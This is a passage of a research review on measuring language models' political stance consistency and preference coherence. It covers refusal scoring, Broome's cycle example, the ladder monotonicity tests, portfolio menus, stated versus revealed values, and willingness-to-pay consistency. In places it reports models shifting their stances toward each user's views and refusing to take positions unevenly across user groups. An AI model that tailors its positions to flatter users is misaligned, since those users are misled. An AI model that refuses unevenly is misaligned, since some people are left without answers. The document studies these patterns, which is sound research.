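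Timoneda reports results both with refusals left out and with refusals scored as 5, the midpoint. The table shows how far the average stance moves towards the user's side for each step in the user's views, so 0 means everyone gets the same answer.

| System and topic | Answers refused | Refusals left out | Refusals scored as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, abortion | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, abortion | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
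| Claude Opus 4.8, abortion | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, climate change | 16% | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Gemma looks more consistent when refusals are left out. It took a position in only 52% to 58% of its answers to climate sceptics, against at least 96% for everyone else, but the positions it did take stayed close to the scientific consensus. On abortion, scoring refusals as neutral makes DeepSeek look more consistent. Its few answers followed the user's views closely, but the many refusals scored as 5 nearly hide this. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in at most 5% of its answers to anyone else, a difference that neither column shows. Researchers therefore need to report how often a model takes a position with each group, separately from the positions it takes.

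Scoring a refusal as 5 also assumes that it favours neither side. Timoneda hand-scored 555 answers that the judges had excluded, giving 347 a 5 and the other 208 a 6 or 7. A human reader therefore judged that more than a third of these answers leaned slightly towards legal abortion.

Removing disputed answers is riskier than a low overall dispute rate suggests, because one model or topic can lose far more answers than the rest. Timoneda dropped the 6.1% of answers that the judges labeled differently, which removed about 28% of Gemma's answers on climate change. In many of the climate disputes, the judges disagreed about whether the system had taken a position or asserted a default. Both labels lead to a stance score on the same scale, so merging them would have kept many of these answers. In other studies, disputes may be concentrated in qualified answers, and dropping those would leave mostly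 firm ones. Nearly all of Timoneda's main results held when either judge alone scored every answer and none were dropped, but the gun-control result did not.

Giving refusals a score can also hide a change between versions of one system. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, where 10 means legal in all cases. Among answers that took a position, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 with Grok 3 to 4.4 with Grok 4.3.

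## When a set of choices shows coherent preferences

Researchers have to decide which options and which answers count as the same before they can call a model's preferences coherent. Mazeika and colleagues predicted 92% of GPT-4o's new choices from a single ranking of outcomes. That ranking is meaningful only because they treated each outcome as the same option in every pairing.

### How redescribing the options removes a cycle

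The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), discusses a man called Maurice, whose choices form a cycle. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. No ranking of three options fits these choices. But as Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains, Maurice has a possible defence. Staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. Maurice can therefore claim to have four options, which fit one ranking from best to worst:

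1. staying at home instead of visiting Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of mountaineering

Any set of choices between pairs looks coherent if we describe each option partly by its alternative. Each option then appears in only one choice, so the preferences can't form a cycle, which needs options that appear in two. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes would become 249,500, and some utility function would fit any answers, even coin tosses. That function would predict nothing about new pairs, so accuracy on new pairs is better evidence of coherent preferences than a good fit.

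A finer test for whether two answers are the same lowers measured consistency or leaves it unchanged. Applying a finer test to the options has the opposite effect. It removes conflicts between choices, because two choices can conflict only if they involve some of the same options.

Broome concludes that coherence is an empty requirement unless something limits these distinctions. One limit he proposes is to count two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one to leave the better fruit for the host. Broome's limit would probably let us count taking the small apple as a different option when it leaves the big one for the host. Changing an option's label from A to B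 would not make it a different option, since a label gives no reason to prefer anything.

This limit requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, so people who think any consistent preferences are rational will reject it. James Dreier suggested instead asking Maurice whether the relation between the two options matters to him, for example by having him compare mountaineering with "staying at home instead of visiting Rome". Mamou objects that someone can have a good reason for a cycle without having the preference that Dreier's question tests for.

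### One hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar avoid much of this difficulty in *Incoherent Values?* by testing whether a model still prefers an outcome after that outcome improves. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property, such as the severity of a recession. The seven versions form a ladder, with the original in the middle. After several checks, they kept 100 ladders.

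Each model then compared every version with the same 30 statements from outside its ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, without random sampling. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, each the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's version. Each model has 3,000 of these curves.

Ajayi and colleagues treat choosing the fourth version over a statement and choosing the fifth version over it as expressions of the same preference. A model that prefers the fourth should also prefer the fifth, which is better in the one respect that changed. Their main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall:

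$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Failing curve | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The second curve fails because the fifth version won one trial fewer than the fourth.

The next table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning before answering. The third column gives the share of curves with a statistically significant rise. The last column gives the number of ladders on which the model always chose the higher version when it compared that ladder's versions with each other.

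| Model, reasoning off → on | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise | Ladders ordered perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 24 → 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 56 → 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 70 → 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 74 → 72 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 47 → 20 |
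| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 63 → 49 |

Across the 16 combinations of model and setting, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, that coherence does not grow with capability, and that reasoning helps more than size. In the GPT-5.4 family, Mini did better than the larger Standard model in both settings, and Nano with reasoning beat Standard without it. But the evidence for reasoning comes almost entirely from this family. Reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

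### How much of the failure is incoherence

The test is strict because a curve passes only if all six steps go the right way. If each step independently did so 92% of the time, only about 61% of curves would pass.

A curve can also fail the test without containing an incoherent preference. Ajayi and colleagues describe the problem as a model that prefers the fourth version to some statement, and the fifth version to the fourth, but the statement to the fifth version. This requires the win rate against the statement to fall from above one half to below it. If the win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the curve fails the test even though the model still usually chooses the same option.

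Mazeika and colleagues' utility model allows such falls. Suppose the outside statement has an average utility of 0 and a variance of ½. A version with an average of 1 and a variance of ½ beats it 84% of the time. A better version, with an average of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, beats it only 80% of the time. The curve falls even though the ranking is coherent. In this model, however, it cannot fall below 50% for a version that ranks above the statement.

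The paper's other measures give some idea of the size of the dips. Isotonic R² is 1 if a curve never changes direction and lower the further it is from doing so. Its average was 0.932. Since passing curves score at most 1, the failing ones must average at least about 0.83. The failing curve in the example above would score 0.998, while a model that went from never choosing the ladder's version to always choosing it, with one complete reversal along the way (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1), would score 0.71. The typical failure therefore seems larger than one stray answer but smaller than a complete reversal. (The measure also gives full marks to a curve that falls steadily, because it uses the better of a rising and a falling fit.)

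The test for a rising trend does check the direction, and it found a significant rise in 77.2% of curves. This probably overstates the evidence, because the test counts ten repeats without random sampling as separate answers, though they are nearly identical. A regression gives stronger evidence. It used only the outside statement and the version's place on the ladder to predict choices it had not been fitted to, with an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.664 after the researchers shuffled the places. So the models do respond to the improvements, but not reliably at every step.

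Option order could explain some of the failures, but only if its effect varies. Let $u$ be the advantage of the ladder's version and $b$ a fixed lean towards the letter A. Pooled over both orders, the win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F(u+b) + F(u-b)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is a function that rises with its argument. The win rate then rises with $u$ whatever the value of $b$, so a fixed lean cannot cause a dip. A lean that depends on the wording can. A version that wins in both orders scores 1, and a better version whose wording makes the model answer "A" both times scores ½. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, which would leave little room for this effect. Separate curves for each order would settle the question.

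A curve can also pass without giving much evidence of coherent preferences. If a model rejects all seven versions in favour of a much better statement, the curve is flat and passes. Those choices are coherent, but they hardly test how the model ranks the seven versions. For Opus with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% of curves passed without a clear rise. Reasoning lowered the share of significant rises for every model in the table. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from more one-sided answers, which produce more flat curves.

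### Who decides that a step is an improvement

The test also depends on GPT-5.5, which checked the ladders. It compared every pair of versions on each ladder, ranked all seven from a shuffled list, and judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 candidate ladders, nine clearly passed this last check on all six steps, 22 failed it, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones if they passed the other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders contain a step that GPT-5.5 did not clearly approve.

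If GPT-5.5 misjudges a step in a ladder or has an unusual preference, a model that disagrees with it will look incoherent. This is a real risk for the 29 ladders about US politics, since someone who opposes a policy will find a stronger version of it worse. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the tested models agreed with the order of the versions in 91% to 99% of direct comparisons. The models' failures would then conflict with their own preferences, not just GPT-5.5's.

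This reply is strong for GPT-5.4 Standard. Without reasoning, it ordered 70 ladders perfectly in both option orders. Even if every curve from the other 30 ladders failed, at most 59% of the curves from those 70 could have passed (41.3 divided by 70), so at least 41% failed. The same calculation gives a minimum of 31% with reasoning. It gives no minimum for Nano without reasoning, which ordered only 24 ladders perfectly, so many of Nano's failures could come from ordering the items differently than intended.

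Direct comparisons may still exaggerate how much a step affects a model's choices. Placing two nearly identical sentences side by side makes the difference obvious, but the same difference may be too slight to affect a comparison with something unrelated. Ajayi and colleagues accept that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring versions. Opus 4.6, which got the highest score, may also have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders.

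The differences between topics are hard to interpret because there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. Without reasoning, 68% of the models' curves about life and species passed, but only 38% of those about personal freedom did. The researchers suggest that models have absorbed people's disagreements about freedom and religion from their training data.

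### Whether the odds hold when the menu changes

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between two investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the first two. They treat choosing the first portfolio over the second as the same preference whether or not the third is available. Broome's limit supports this, because a clearly worse third portfolio gives no reason to change one's mind about the other two.

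They required more than the same choice, though. The odds between the first two portfolios also had to stay the same. If $D$ is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

The score is 1 if the odds do not change and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. The average score ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.301. A score of 0.122 means the odds change by a factor of about 15.

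The models' rankings were much steadier. All 12 models always gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk, and the share of portfolio triples without a cycle ranged from 86% to 100%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's preferences are fairly stable in order but not in strength.

The score also penalises models with strong preferences. Suppose adding the third portfolio always changes the log-odds by 10%. A model with log-odds of 1 scores 0.95, while one with log-odds of 20 scores 0.24, even though it almost never changes its choice. For the same difference in value, Gemma 4's log-odds changed nearly 40 times as much as Llama's, which may explain much of the gap between their scores.

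Buchanan and Foster also offered each model the same portfolio twice, as option A and as option B. Several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, put nearly all their probability on one label. The choice makes no difference to an investor, but it shows that forcing a model to choose can make indifference look like a firm preference. For the ranking tests, they averaged over both orders to remove this effect.

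### When "no preference" is an allowed answer

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models decline to choose. They compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in their stated preferences and in their choices between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, which the researchers call revealed preferences. Stated preferences came from asking directly which of two values matters more. The researchers count choosing privacy over truthfulness in the abstract as the same preference as choosing an action that protects privacy but sacrifices truthfulness.

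Allowing models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" changed the results greatly. On the direct questions, models gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings.

- When they allowed neutral answers only to the direct questions, the two rankings usually matched better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
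- When they also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

The first result suggests that forced choices mix real priorities with near-ties, and that removing the near-ties leaves a ranking that better predicts behaviour. But the correlation of 0.7 doesn't measure how often the model had a priority. The second result is weaker evidence that models' words and actions conflict, because some models gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that few choices remained to rank.

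"Depends" and "equal preference" also mean different things. If someone is exactly indifferent between two jobs, a small pay rise for one should make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they had no settled comparison rather than an equal preference. A test could separate the two cases in models by improving one option slightly, as the ladders do, while still allowing neutral answers.

A model can correctly report that a user is indifferent without choosing accordingly. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose on behalf of simulated users, so the result concerns assigned preferences, not the models' own. They told models that a user had no preference about something, such as colour, and then changed an unrelated trait, such as the user's attitude to risk. This noticeably shifted the choice in 38% to 76% of test cases, depending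 on the model, compared with at most 3.6% when the user had a definite preference. Models often described the user's neutrality accurately but shifted their choices anyway. Adding an "indifferent" option did not reliably help.

### Whether prices agree with choices

Asking for amounts of money is a more demanding test. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also showed the models two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

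Suppose a model gives $200 as the most a person would pay for room X and $260 as the most they would pay for room Y. If X costs $150 and Y costs $180, the person gains $50 from X and $80 from Y. The model should therefore answer that Y could cost $30 more before the person became indifferent between the rooms. Ford and colleagues treat the two maximum prices and the $30 as expressions of one preference.

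The researchers asked each question 15 times and checked whether any set of values could explain the average answers. All six models failed this test overall. The best-fitting values missed the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The two kinds of question gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. The models were therefore fairly consistent on the coarser test of which offer the person prefers, though this count includes only reversals unlikely to be due to chance.

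The number of significant failures is a poor guide to which model is most consistent. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest, but also the largest error on hotels. Its answers may have varied more between repeats, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect.

The questions may also cause some of the mismatch. The most that someone would pay for a room can depend on what else is available, and the single-room question doesn't specify this. If a model's answer assumes there are cheaper hotels nearby, it values a different option from the one in the two-offer question. This defence resembles Maurice's and is more plausible when a question is ambiguous than when a label changes.

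### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman treat two very different behaviors as signs of the same preference: choosing one outcome over another, and writing better when the chosen outcome is the prize. The models' rankings predicted further choices well, but blind judges detected no difference in the writing.

Each comparison paired an outcome from the top third of a model's own ranking with one from the bottom third. The preferred outcome did not produce clearly better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and writing task. On average, the work it produced won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so a small effect is still possible.

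The judges could detect differences in quality. Work improved when the prompt urged effort, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better piece 61.2% of the time. When success would fund a harmful cause, judges preferred the result over work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers had removed refusals. Models may have learned in training to hold back on harmful requests, so the lower rate might not reflect their rankings.

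Effort may be a poor measure of some of these preferences. Many of the prizes involved saving lives, and a conscientious writer would try equally hard to save one person or a thousand, even with a strong preference for saving the thousand. The policy proposals are a better test because a model might oppose some of them.

Other behaviour may follow the rankings more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is more like choosing between outcomes than writing a good essay is, so a ranking could influence a model's advice without affecting its effort.
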